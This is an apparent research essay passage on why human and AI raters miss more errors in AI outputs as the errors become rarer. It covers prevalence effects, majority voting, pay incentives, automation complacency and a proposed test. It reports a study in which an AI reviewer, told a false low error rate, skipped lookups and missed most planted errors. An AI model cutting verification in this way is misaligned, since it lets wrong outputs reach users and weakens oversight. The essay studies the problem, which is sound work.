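The number of wrong outputs approved cannot rise once prevalence is low enough, because a rater cannot miss more than 100% of the wrong outputs. If a rater used to approve 79 wrong outputs per 1,000 and the improved model produces only 50 per 1,000, the number approved must fall even if the rater approves every output.

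In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% at 50% prevalence to 30% at 1% prevalence. The miss rate grew by a factor of 4.3 while prevalence fell by a factor of 50, so the number of missed tools dropped from 35 to 3 per 1,000 displays. At 1% prevalence there were only 10 tools per 1,000 displays, so people would have missed fewer than 35 even if they had missed every one. At 10% prevalence, the miss rate was 16%, which amounts to 16 missed tools per 1,000 displays.

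Misses per 1,000 items can fall while total misses rise if people check more items. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a baggage experiment in which volunteers missed about 20% of guns and knives at 50% prevalence and about 40% at 2%. The article illustrates the two levels with 20 threats in 40 bags and 20 threats in 1,000 bags. At those miss rates, misses per 1,000 bags would fall from 100 to 8, but total misses would double from 4 to 8 because the miss rate doubles and the number of threats stays the same.

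Raters could approve more wrong outputs in total after a model improves. If the model's error rate halves and its users send twice as many outputs for review, raters see as many wrong outputs as before, so any increase in the miss rate means they approve more of them. Those wrong approvals would still be a smaller share of everything the raters judged, unless the miss rate had at least doubled.

When a model improves only slightly, a smaller rise in the miss rate is enough to increase the number of wrong outputs approved per 1,000. If prevalence in a rater's queue fell by 18%, as the share of responses with an error did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's test, the miss rate would have to grow by more than 22%, for example from 30% to 37%, to increase the number of wrong approvals. For the rater in the table, starting from a prevalence of 10%, the miss rate would grow by only 8%, from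 54% to 58%, so the number of wrong approvals would fall.

A change in the errors themselves could have a larger effect. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and their colleagues, the miss rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when wrong answers became more persuasive. With that increase, raters would approve more wrong outputs even if prevalence fell, as long as it fell by less than 37%. If better models make errors that are harder to see, the number of wrong outputs approved seems more likely to rise for that reason than from rarity alone.

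### Why a majority vote may not help

Developers often ask several people to judge the same item and accept the majority's answer. This works well when each person is usually right and different people make different mistakes. It can fail when targets are rare, because raters who expect few targets are all likely to demand more evidence before reporting one, and so may miss the same targets.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in Study 1 of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using data from earlier blood-cell experiments by Trueblood and her colleagues. Students at Vanderbilt University classified images of white blood cells as blast cells or normal cells. The 300 images, half of which showed blast cells, came from patients, and three specialists in blood disease had supplied the correct answers.

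In one experiment, 39 students worked through blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students began with two blocks at 50% then did twelve blocks at either 10% or 90%. The students practised with feedback but received none in the main blocks. Before each block, the researchers told them what proportion of the cells would be blasts.

As expected, people missed more blasts when blasts were rare and made more false alarms when they were common. *Prevalence induced Biases in Medical Image Decision-making* (Trueblood, 2019) reports that the students' criterion changed with prevalence but their ability to tell the cells apart did not. The 10% blocks always came after the 50% blocks, so tiredness could have added some misses. But the students in the 90% group did as many blocks and missed fewer blasts, so tiredness can't be the main cause.

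Epping and colleagues drew seven people's answers at random for each image and took the majority as the crowd's answer. They repeated this 100 times. They chose seven partly because some images had only seven answers and partly because real medical labelling projects rarely collect more than ten.

Majority votes reduced both kinds of error in most conditions, except for misses at 10% prevalence and false alarms at 90%. At 10% prevalence, the average person missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the majority's miss rate rose as the crowd grew from one person to three, five and seven.

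A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each judge has the same probability q of answering correctly, independently of the others. A majority of three is correct if all three are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is correct = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

A majority vote is more likely than a single vote to catch a target when q, the chance that a single vote catches it, is above 50%, and less likely when q is below 50%. For a target with a miss rate of 51.1%, q is 48.9%, so a majority vote of three would miss it 51.6% of the time, and a majority vote of seven would miss it 52.4% of the time.

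The calculation treats every target as equally hard. In practice some errors are obvious and almost everyone misses others, so an average miss rate above 50% doesn't guarantee that a majority vote will do worse than a single rater. Suppose 40% of raters miss each of four wrong outputs, and everyone misses a fifth. The average miss rate is 52%, but a majority vote of three raters would miss 48%. A majority vote can also do worse than a single rater when the average miss rate is below 50%. If 60% of raters miss each of four wrong outputs and nobody misses the fifth, the average is 48% and a majority vote of three would miss 52%.

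Epping and colleagues' formula produces the failure even with independent votes, though they attribute it partly to correlated errors. Correlated errors are a further problem because they limit how much a crowd can help even when its members are usually right. *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) adds that signal detection theory cannot distinguish between the biases that may produce the prevalence effect. A majority vote can fail under any of them, because whether it fails depends only on how often people miss each target.

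The rater in the worked example misses 54% of wrong outputs at 10% prevalence, close to the students' 51.1%. The students' d′ may not have been 2, but their high miss rate is about what we would expect from people trying to be right as often as possible. A group of such people can do worse than one of them alone. The next table shows the results at 2% prevalence for three raters who each have a d′ of 2, use their own best cut-off and make independent mistakes.

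| Decision rule | Miss rate | Wrong approvals per 1,000 | Correct outputs flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 83% | 17 | 2 |
| Flag if at least two of three raters flag | 92% | 18 | 0 |
| Flag if any of three raters flags | 57% | 11 | 5 |

A majority vote of three raters misses more errors than a single rater and makes slightly more mistakes in total. Each rater has already set a strict cut-off for flagging an output because errors are rare, and requiring two flags makes the group stricter still. At 50% prevalence, a majority of three would instead cut the miss rate from 16% to 7%.

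Flagging an output when any rater objects reduces misses but adds a few more false alarms. The benefit would be smaller with real raters, who tend to overlook the same persuasive errors. A developer could try to change the raters' cut-offs instead of the voting rule. Epping's team tested that approach in a separate field experiment by changing how often targets appeared in the feedback.

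## Why careful checking pays less as errors become rare

The calculations of best cut-offs kept d′ fixed, which assumes that raters gather the same evidence however rare errors are. But raters can choose how carefully to check. They can open the cited source, redo the arithmetic or run the code, or they can read an answer once and judge it by whether it sounds right. Raters who put in less effort have less evidence to judge from, whereas a shift in criterion only changes how they use the evidence they have.

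Careful checking prevents fewer mistakes as errors become rarer, even when the rater makes the best use of the evidence. At 50% prevalence, someone who approves everything makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, while a rater with a d′ of 2 and the best cut-off makes 159. Checking therefore prevents 341 mistakes at 50% prevalence, but only 30 at 10% and about 2 at 2%. If each check takes five minutes, the rater prevents a mistake every 15 minutes at 50% prevalence but needs more than 40 hours to prevent one at 2%. Checking is worth more to a developer who considers misses worse than false alarms, but its value still approaches zero as errors disappear.

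A rater who puts in less effort can look like one who has become more reluctant to flag, as can someone who stops a search early. Suppose a rater who flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of acceptable ones starts approving every other output without reading it. Both rates halve, to 40% and 5%. This raises c, the measure of reluctance to flag, from 0.22 to 0.95 and lowers d′, the measure of how well the rater separates wrong outputs from acceptable ones, from 2.1 to 1.4.

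The two problems need different remedies. A developer can ask raters to flag every doubt, which helps if they notice suspicious dates but let them pass, but does little if they never look up the dates. Mind wandering is usually involuntary, whereas raters who put in less effort may be acting sensibly, given what they gain from checking.

### Paying for accuracy when the AI is usually right

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system becomes more reliable, an employer must pay people more to keep checking it carefully. According to a partly AI-generated summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm may then rationally delay adopting better AI, let the AI work unchecked and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. It may do so even when careful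 human checking would produce the best results.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, an AI assistant gives a worker an output that is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses how much effort to spend checking it, and the employer can't observe this choice. More effort makes the worker more likely to catch an error, but with diminishing returns and a rising burden on the worker. The employer pays the worker based on which final outputs are correct.

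An example with invented numbers shows why this becomes expensive. Suppose a check costs the worker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a bonus B for each correct output. Checking raises the chance of a correct output by 0.8p, so it pays the worker only if:

B × 0.8p ≥ $1

The bonus must be at least $6.25 when 20% of the AI's outputs are wrong, $25 when 5% are wrong and $125 when 1% are wrong. When 1% are wrong, the employer pays $125 for almost every output to get $1 worth of checking. A worker who never checks earns the bonus 99% of the time, compared with 99.8% for one who always checks.

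The first theorem quantifies this for linear payments, such as a fixed amount for each correct output or for each correct output in a random spot check. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least C/p, where p is the error rate and C depends on the effort but not on p. A tenfold fall in the error rate therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

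The second theorem covers any payment that rises with the number of correct outputs, including bonuses for reaching a target and payments for agreeing with other workers. The expected payment must be at least:

μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))

Here μ converts money into its value to the worker, and μ⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For a worker who values every dollar equally, the minimum is C log(1/p). It still grows without limit as errors disappear, but much more slowly than C/p. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, C log(1/p) triples, while C/p becomes a hundred times as large.

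Both theorems assume that payments can't be negative. In the example, a $125 fine for each wrong output would give the worker the same incentive as the $125 bonus. At a 1% error rate, a worker who checked everything would pay the fine once in 500 outputs, or 25 cents per output on average. The employer would only have to compensate the worker for these fines and for the effort of checking, but few raters would accept such a contract.

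The second theorem is also narrower than "any payment scheme" suggests, because Yin and colleagues require a single pay rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can adapt the rule to it. At 1%, for example, they could divide the work into batches of 100 and pay $221 for each batch without an error. Checking everything would raise the chance of an error-free batch from 37% to 82%, which is just enough to justify $100 worth of effort. The expected payment would be about $1.80 per output, and about the same at an error rate of 0.1% with batches of 1,000 and a bonus ten times as large. However, the employer would have to find out whether whole batches were free of errors, which itself takes a lot of checking.

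Another way to avoid the problem is to pay for errors caught instead of final accuracy. A reward of $125 for each genuine error caught would cost the employer only $1 per output at a 1% error rate, because workers wouldn't be paid for outputs already correct. But the employer would still have to pay more for each error caught as errors became rarer, and workers would wait a long time between rewards. Yin and colleagues propose paying workers for catching errors the employer has inserted on purpose.

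The theorems describe workers who know the error rate and care only about money and effort. Many raters presumably also want to do the job well, so their effort may not collapse as the theorems predict. Still, paying raters for accuracy gives them less and less reason to check as errors become rarer.

### How long a well-informed checker should look

Even someone who cares about every error should check less as errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a checker who wants to minimise total time, including the time other people later lose to missed errors.

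Let q be the model's error rate. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

The constant κ (kappa) is the average time a checker needs to find an error when one is present. If κ is 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes and 86% in 10, so the checker finds fewer errors in each additional minute.

Suppose fixing an error takes R minutes if the checker finds it, but the error costs L minutes if it gets through. After V minutes, the chance that the output contains an error the checker hasn't found is q × e^(−V/κ). The next minute of checking finds such an error with a probability of roughly 1/κ and saves L − R minutes if it does. It is worth spending only if:

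q × e^(−V/κ) × (L − R)/κ > 1

The checker should therefore stop when the remaining risk, q × e^(−V/κ), falls to κ/(L − R). Lijo calls this value q†, and it doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong, so a better model lets the checker reach it sooner. The best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), and if q is below q†, the output isn't worth checking.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, fixing an error takes 10 minutes, and an error that gets through loses 600 minutes. This puts the threshold q† at 5/590, or about 0.85%. The miss rate is q†/q when the error rate q is above q†, and 100% when it is below.

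| Model's error rate (q) | Best checking time per output | Miss rate | Wrong approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

The miss rate rises from 4% to 85% as the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, even though this checker judges the costs correctly, knows the error rate and never gets bored. The checker still approves the same number of wrong outputs. Until the error rate falls below q†, people who use the checked outputs therefore get their work faster, but with just as many errors.

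The result changes slightly if the checker stops at the first error found, as a rater can when they only have to accept or reject an output. Lijo calculates that raters then approve more wrong outputs as the model improves, from 6.0 per 1,000 outputs when the model's error rate is 30% to 7.7 at 10% and 8.4 at 2%.

The constant number of wrong approvals also depends on the assumption that checking always leaves some chance of an undiscovered error. That is reasonable for a long and complicated argument, but a rater can finish checking an answer with three dates in it. Lijo shows that with other formulas for the chance of finding an error, the number of wrong approvals is no longer constant. The model also assumes that each output has at most one error and that raters raise no false alarms.

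Raters may also have a much higher q† than the developer would like. If a rater loses the equivalent of only one hour from a missed error, and the other figures stay the same, q† rises to 10%. The rater would then stop checking a model that was wrong 5% of the time, even if the developer later lost ten hours to each error. To prevent this, the developer would again have to solve the contracting problem of making the rater share enough of the loss.

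### When the checker overrates the model

A checker who thinks errors are rarer than they are stops too soon. In Lijo's example, someone who believes the error rate is 2% when it is 20% checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8 and misses 42% of errors instead of 4%. They save about 12 minutes per output on checking and repairs, but lose so much time later to missed errors that total time rises by 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake, believing that errors are ten times as common as they are, wastes only about 7 minutes.

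Overconfidence can make wrong approvals rise sharply after a small improvement in the model. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but its reputation improves so much that checkers believe the new rate is below 0.85% and stop checking. Wrong approvals then rise from 8.5 to 40 per 1,000. The miss rate grows about sixfold, while prevalence falls by only a fifth.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which workers divide limited time between projects. If workers judge the AI's ability accurately, making the AI larger improves the joint performance of worker and AI. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort so much that making the AI larger can lower joint performance over some range of sizes. Underrating the AI slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it.

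### An AI reviewer that was misled about the error rate

Lijo tested how overconfidence affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received short briefs drafted by a smaller Claude model, each containing nine financial figures about three companies. In some briefs, Lijo had replaced one figure with a wrong one. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' published accounts. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each wrong figure that reached the client as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

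In the main comparison, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, out of a possible 9, and missed the error in 9 of the 12 briefs that had one, a miss rate of 75%. Those 9 briefs were 22.5% of the full set.

The results are unusually clear evidence that the reviewer's effort fell without a criterion shift, meaning a change in its standard for judging what it found. Across the three groups of reviews in this part of the experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed it. The 16 wrong figures it missed were all in briefs where it hadn't looked up any such line. The third group included a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer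 described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

When Lijo stated the true rate, the reviewer also checked more as the rate rose, but the increase was sudden, whereas the model predicts a gradual one. In 96% of these reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and from 10% upwards it always checked everything. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, derive similar sudden changes for a rational human worker. In their model, a tiny difference in workers' ability to verify outputs can lead to very different behaviour.

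The experiment does not show how human raters behave, because the reviewer was a model. Its instructions gave the costs and an error rate, and in many reviews it calculated whether checking was worthwhile. Human raters seldom have such figures, and they may check because of habit or pride, or check less carefully because they are tired. They also learn error rates from experience, whereas Lijo told the model the rate. The experiment tested only one reviewer model on one kind of task. It also could not measure misses at very low prevalence, because none of the briefs in the 2% condition contained an error.

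### People who supervise reliable machines

Decades earlier, psychologists began to study a similar problem in aircraft cockpits called automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested it with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored four gauges for malfunctions. They had to correct any malfunction the system missed.

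Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. For some participants, the system always detected 14 of them (87.5%), leaving 2 for the person to notice. For others, it always detected 9 (56.25%), leaving 7. For the rest, it alternated between these rates from block to block. People with the alternating system soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with a constant system continued to miss many more.

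People did equally badly with the better constant system, which failed twice per block, and the worse one, which failed seven times. If rarity alone reduced vigilance, people using the better system should have missed a larger share of its failures. Parasuraman and his co-authors conclude that the number of failures can't explain the benefit of the alternating system. They think that when reliability doesn't change, people decide early how good the system is and then stop watching closely.

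This is weak evidence against a simple rule that people miss more failures whenever a machine improves. With 24 people in four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Even the better system failed on 12.5% of malfunctions, so we can't conclude from the experiment how people would monitor a machine that fails on 1%. The participants also didn't know either failure rate. The researchers had told them only that the system was not completely reliable and that they should focus on the other two tasks.

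In a later report on this research, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Raters usually have just one task, which is reassuring, but if they earn a fixed amount per output, the next output always competes for their time. Experience is unlikely to protect them, because a review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

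More recent experiments with AI provide better evidence that people reduce their effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI adviser, a good one, a worse one or none, and told them which they had. The worse adviser was 75% accurate, according to Collins's blog post about the experiment, *Human-AI collaboration*. An international survey had measured the applicants' mathematical ability, so each decision had a right answer.

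Recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on each application than recruiters with worse AI, and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. They were also less accurate overall, so better advice led to more wrong decisions in total, not just a higher miss rate. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. They improved on the worse AI's advice, but their independence became a disadvantage when the AI was perfect.

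Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which recruiters make an effort only when the AI leaves them in doubt. A more accurate AI gives more clear-cut advice, so recruiters examine fewer applications themselves and miss the cases in which that advice is wrong. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI is lowest when the AI is of intermediate quality, because recruiters do all the work when the AI is useless and don't need to do any when it is perfect. An AI that has only just become good enough to trust may therefore be riskier than one that is almost never wrong.

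The recruiters were choosing candidates, not rating the AI, and the worse AI's errors weren't rare. But the recruiters knew how good their AI was, and in that respect the experiment is closer to a rater's situation than the flight simulation is. That knowledge may also explain why quality affected them when it made no difference to people with the constant systems, who had to judge reliability from experience while busy with other tasks.

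Fact-checking resembles a rater's work more than recruiting does. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people judged claims with the help of AI predictions. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the recruiters did with better advisers. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated how precise their own judgments were. A rater who checks less but remains overconfident could flag good outputs on weak evidence as well as approve bad ones, so less effort won't necessarily mean fewer flags.

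## Whether the effect carries over to people who rate AI outputs

Most of the evidence that rarity makes people miss more comes from images, and nobody in the experiments described so far rated the same wrong outputs at different error rates. We can therefore only infer whether a better model will lead raters to miss a larger share of its errors. The argument that it will has four premises:

1. Wrong outputs become rarer among the outputs that raters see.
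2. Raters know or sense that wrong outputs have become rarer.
3. They then demand more evidence before flagging an output, or check less carefully.
4. Nothing else improves their detection of errors enough to compensate.

If all four are true, the miss rate rises. It can also rise when some of them are false, because raters who hadn't changed would still miss more errors if the errors were harder to see.

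### Whether errors become rarer in the queue

Developers learn little from paying people to approve good answers, but they can use a cheap automatic score to select the outputs most likely to be wrong and send raters those. If they sent a random sample instead, errors would become rarer in the raters' queue at the same rate as in the model's outputs.

Such selection can greatly increase the share of items that contain errors. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked 46,479 machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by their estimated risk of error. A panel of language models then labelled a sample of them. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest translations, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection. The riskiest 40% contained 63.2% of the major errors, so if a reviewer received only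 those translations, about 4.6% of them would contain a major error. The exact rates could be wrong because models supplied the labels, but labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Prevalence also depends on what the developer counts as wrong. Including minor errors raises the estimated rate in the same collection from 2.9% to 12.2%. A developer who tightens the guidelines as the model improves could keep the share of unacceptable outputs roughly constant for years.

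Errors may well become rarer in many queues, especially where raters check ordinary user conversations or a random sample for quality control. But a lower error rate in the model doesn't guarantee that raters will see errors less often.

### What raters believe about the error rate

Raters can learn that errors are rare from the developer's announcements or from their own work, but learning from work is slow. A rater who spends three minutes on each output judges 20 an hour, and at 2% prevalence sees a wrong one about every two and a half hours. Someone in a search experiment who searches a new display every three seconds sees a target about every two and a half minutes at the same prevalence. Raters may therefore rely more on a model's reputation than people in search experiments rely on what they've heard about how rare targets are.

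Raters without feedback also know only about the errors they catch. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the same point about institutions, which respond only to the errors that reviewers detect. If 10% of outputs are wrong and a rater catches 70% of the errors, the rater will find 7 errors in every 100 outputs. If the errors become more persuasive and the rater catches only 40%, the rater will find 4. To the rater, this looks the same as a fall in the error rate. Errors that are harder to catch could therefore make raters more reluctant to flag outputs, in addition to being missed more often.

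A rater's belief about the error rate is most harmful when the developer has selected difficult outputs without telling the rater. Consider a rater with a d′ of 2 who sees only the 500 riskiest translations and regards misses and false alarms as equally bad. If the rater uses the best cut-off for the real error rate of 28%, they miss 30% of the errors. If they instead use the best cut-off for the collection's overall error rate of 2.9%, they miss 78% and approve about 217 wrong translations per 1,000 rated, up from 84. Usually in the low-prevalence effect, the higher miss rate is at least partly offset because there are fewer errors to miss, but that doesn't happen here because errors are common in the selected set.

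However, people often make poor use of what they know about an AI system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. If raters also give too little weight to a model's record, their behaviour will change less than the model's improvement justifies. This is only an analogy, because the radiologists combined an AI's prediction with their own reading of a case, whereas raters would be adjusting to an overall error rate.

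### Whether raters flag less or check less

The best support for a shift in raters' criterion comes from the blood-cell experiments, in which people told that targets were rare became more reluctant to report them, even without feedback. The closest evidence for a drop in raters' effort comes from the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people tried less hard when an AI's prediction was confident.

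There is also some evidence from patent examiners. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. This suggests that expert readers who check less approve more bad work, but the examiners checked less because they had less time, not because bad applications had become rare.

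The main objection is that many raters never learn whether they judged a particular output correctly, and the criterion shift was usually small or absent without such feedback.

This objection applies less to reduced effort, because raters can notice without feedback that they have spent an hour looking up sources and found no errors. If only one of the two changes occurs among raters without feedback, it is more likely to be reduced effort.

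### Judging a text and searching a picture

Raters usually don't know what form an error will take, whereas a baggage officer knows roughly what a knife looks like. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that raters must first work out what kind of statement they are reading. A factual report should be true, an inference should be plausible and a calculation should be correct, and a single answer may contain all three.

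This could make raters worse than searchers at telling targets from non-targets. They would then have more reason to rely on prevalence, which would make the effect of rarity larger.

Another difference, which may make the effect smaller, is that a long answer contains many claims, and one false claim can make the whole answer wrong. If an answer has 20 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 18% of answers contain an error. Errors are therefore fairly common for a rater who thinks about whole answers, even though they are rare for one who thinks about individual claims.

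Search experiments suggest that the share of answers containing an error matters more than the share of claims that are false. Researchers varied the share of displays that contained a target, and people missed few targets at 50% prevalence even though each target was only one of many objects. If raters behave similarly, very long answers could prevent much of the effect, because more of them would contain at least one error. But raters who check claims one at a time might respond to the share of false claims instead, and no experiment has compared the effects of the two shares.

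### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters who choose between two answers have no way to say "no target", so a criterion for flagging errors can't affect their choice. In the bell-curve model, a rater picks whichever answer gives the weaker impression of wrongness. If exactly one of the two is wrong, the chance of choosing correctly is:

Φ(d′/√2)

Φ is again the proportion of the standard bell curve below a given point. The formula doesn't include a cut-off or prevalence, so a rater with a d′ of 2 chooses correctly 92% of the time, however rare errors are.

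When raters compare two answers, they may still put in less effort if errors are rare. If each answer has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, 42% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If that chance is 2%, fewer than 4% of pairs do, and in almost all the others both answers are right. Raters then have little reason to check facts and may choose by style.

The rater with a d′ of 2 might check facts in only half of the pairs and choose by style in the rest. If style is unrelated to accuracy, the chance of choosing the wrong answer when exactly one is wrong rises from 8% to 29%. Comparing answers therefore removes one cause of the low-prevalence effect, the shift in criterion, but raters can still miss errors because they skip checks. If developers also let raters reject both answers, the criterion affects the results again.

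### Whether anything else improves detection

Better tools could offset a stricter criterion or reduced effort. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged a language model's guess about which of two answers was right. When the guess was wrong, people who saw the model's arguments for both answers were more accurate than people who did not. The result is promising but comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a test planned in advance.

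AI tools can also make people worse at finding the errors the tools miss. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) studied people who looked for visual defects in video games. When the AI assistant missed a real defect, assisted testers were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for testers working alone. Assisted testers who also received detailed information about defects were right 35.7% of the time, so the extra information seems to have prevented the drop in accuracy.

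How much an AI checker helps also depends on the kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested language models as checkers on clinical notes with one planted error each. When the error was added or altered content, eight versions of the checker scored the faulty note below the correct one 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the figure was 50–63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

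A redesigned checker listed the facts in the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the correct notes. At those rates, about 72% of its flags would be right if 30% of notes had an omission, but only 11% would be right if 2% did. Raters might well start ignoring the flags if so many were false, which would make an AI checker least useful when errors were rare.

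Giving raters more information may be a better approach. In Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment, AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, but access to information about the case that the AI lacked did improve it. For a rater, the equivalent might be the original documents an answer is based on.

These remedies would have to work against errors that may be getting harder to see. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several language models over three rounds. The errors shifted from plain factual mistakes and unstable reasoning to distortions of meaning concealed by fluent language and plausible citations. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on appearances and accepted wrong answers that were well formed.

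This is weak evidence about better models, because the researchers changed both the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is more convincing. Training made wrong answers more persuasive without making them rarer, which is a reason to expect more misses even if none of the first three premises holds.

### People who checked outputs containing known errors

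Researchers have also planted errors in AI outputs, or attributed wrong answers to an AI, to see how well people catch them. In the study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages. They did about as well on omissions as on objective errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. This is a little surprising, since an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded speech, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify for that reason.

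People seem to have done much better with notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes with such an error, reviewers left about one in eight faulty notes uncorrected. The reviewers may have done better because errors were common, or because speech recognition can produce words that make no sense in context, which are much easier to notice than a plausible false statement.

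In the largest of these experiments, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review the mark on one student exercise. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, but the fair mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

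When the suggested mark was too low, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. The gap was 14% larger with the supposed AI, or 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too high, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference, but the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for low marks.

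The remaining error is perhaps more striking than the effect of the label. Even with a colleague's mark, teachers left nearly half of a three-point error in place, although the list showed which answers were correct and they could hardly have missed it. Some may have disagreed about the fair mark, but others were probably reluctant to change the suggested one. Raters could be similarly reluctant to reject a confident answer.

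Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted low marks from the AI because they considered it competent. If so, raters might also defer more as models' reputations improve. But teachers in their study rated human graders as more able than AI graders, whether the mark was too low or too high. Belief in the AI's competence therefore seems unlikely to explain why they deferred to it more than to a colleague.

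The experiment can't show whether people miss more errors when errors are rare, because each teacher saw only one mark and so couldn't learn how often the marks were wrong. Every mark was wrong, so there was no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′ or c.

Neither the physician study, as reported, nor the teacher experiment varied the prevalence of errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the wider literature and lists what each of 18 studies manipulated, such as warnings, explanations, cited sources or expressions of uncertainty. It lists none of them as varying how often the AI was wrong on otherwise identical tasks.

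Two of the 18 come fairly close. Pak and colleagues mixed false answers with correct ones in a quiz and measured both sensitivity and response bias, but they varied the chatbot's politeness. An experiment with management consultants compared tasks the AI could do well with tasks it couldn't, so the work and the errors in it changed along with the AI's reliability.

A limited search found no experiment that varied a language model's error rate while keeping the wrong outputs and the raters comparable. One may exist, but the studies people usually cite about missed AI errors don't make this comparison.

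### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct test would place the same wrong outputs in streams where 30%, 10% or 2% of outputs are wrong, and randomly assign each rater to one stream. Having each person rate all three streams would save money, but people can carry a criterion learned at one prevalence into the next stream.

The streams should be equally long so that tiredness affects them equally. The table shows one way to do this with streams of 300 outputs. Every stream would have the same 216 outputs in the same positions, and the researchers would calculate results only from those. They would vary the other 84 to set each stream's prevalence of errors.

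| Outputs in each stream | 30% wrong | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs used for scoring | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct outputs used for scoring | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Other wrong outputs | 84 | 24 | 0 |
| Other correct outputs | 0 | 60 | 84 |

Because every stream has the same number of scored wrong outputs, the correction for perfect scores couldn't create a false difference in c between streams. Six wrong outputs are too few to represent all of a model's errors, so different raters should get different sets of six from a larger pool, and each set should appear equally often at each of the three prevalences.

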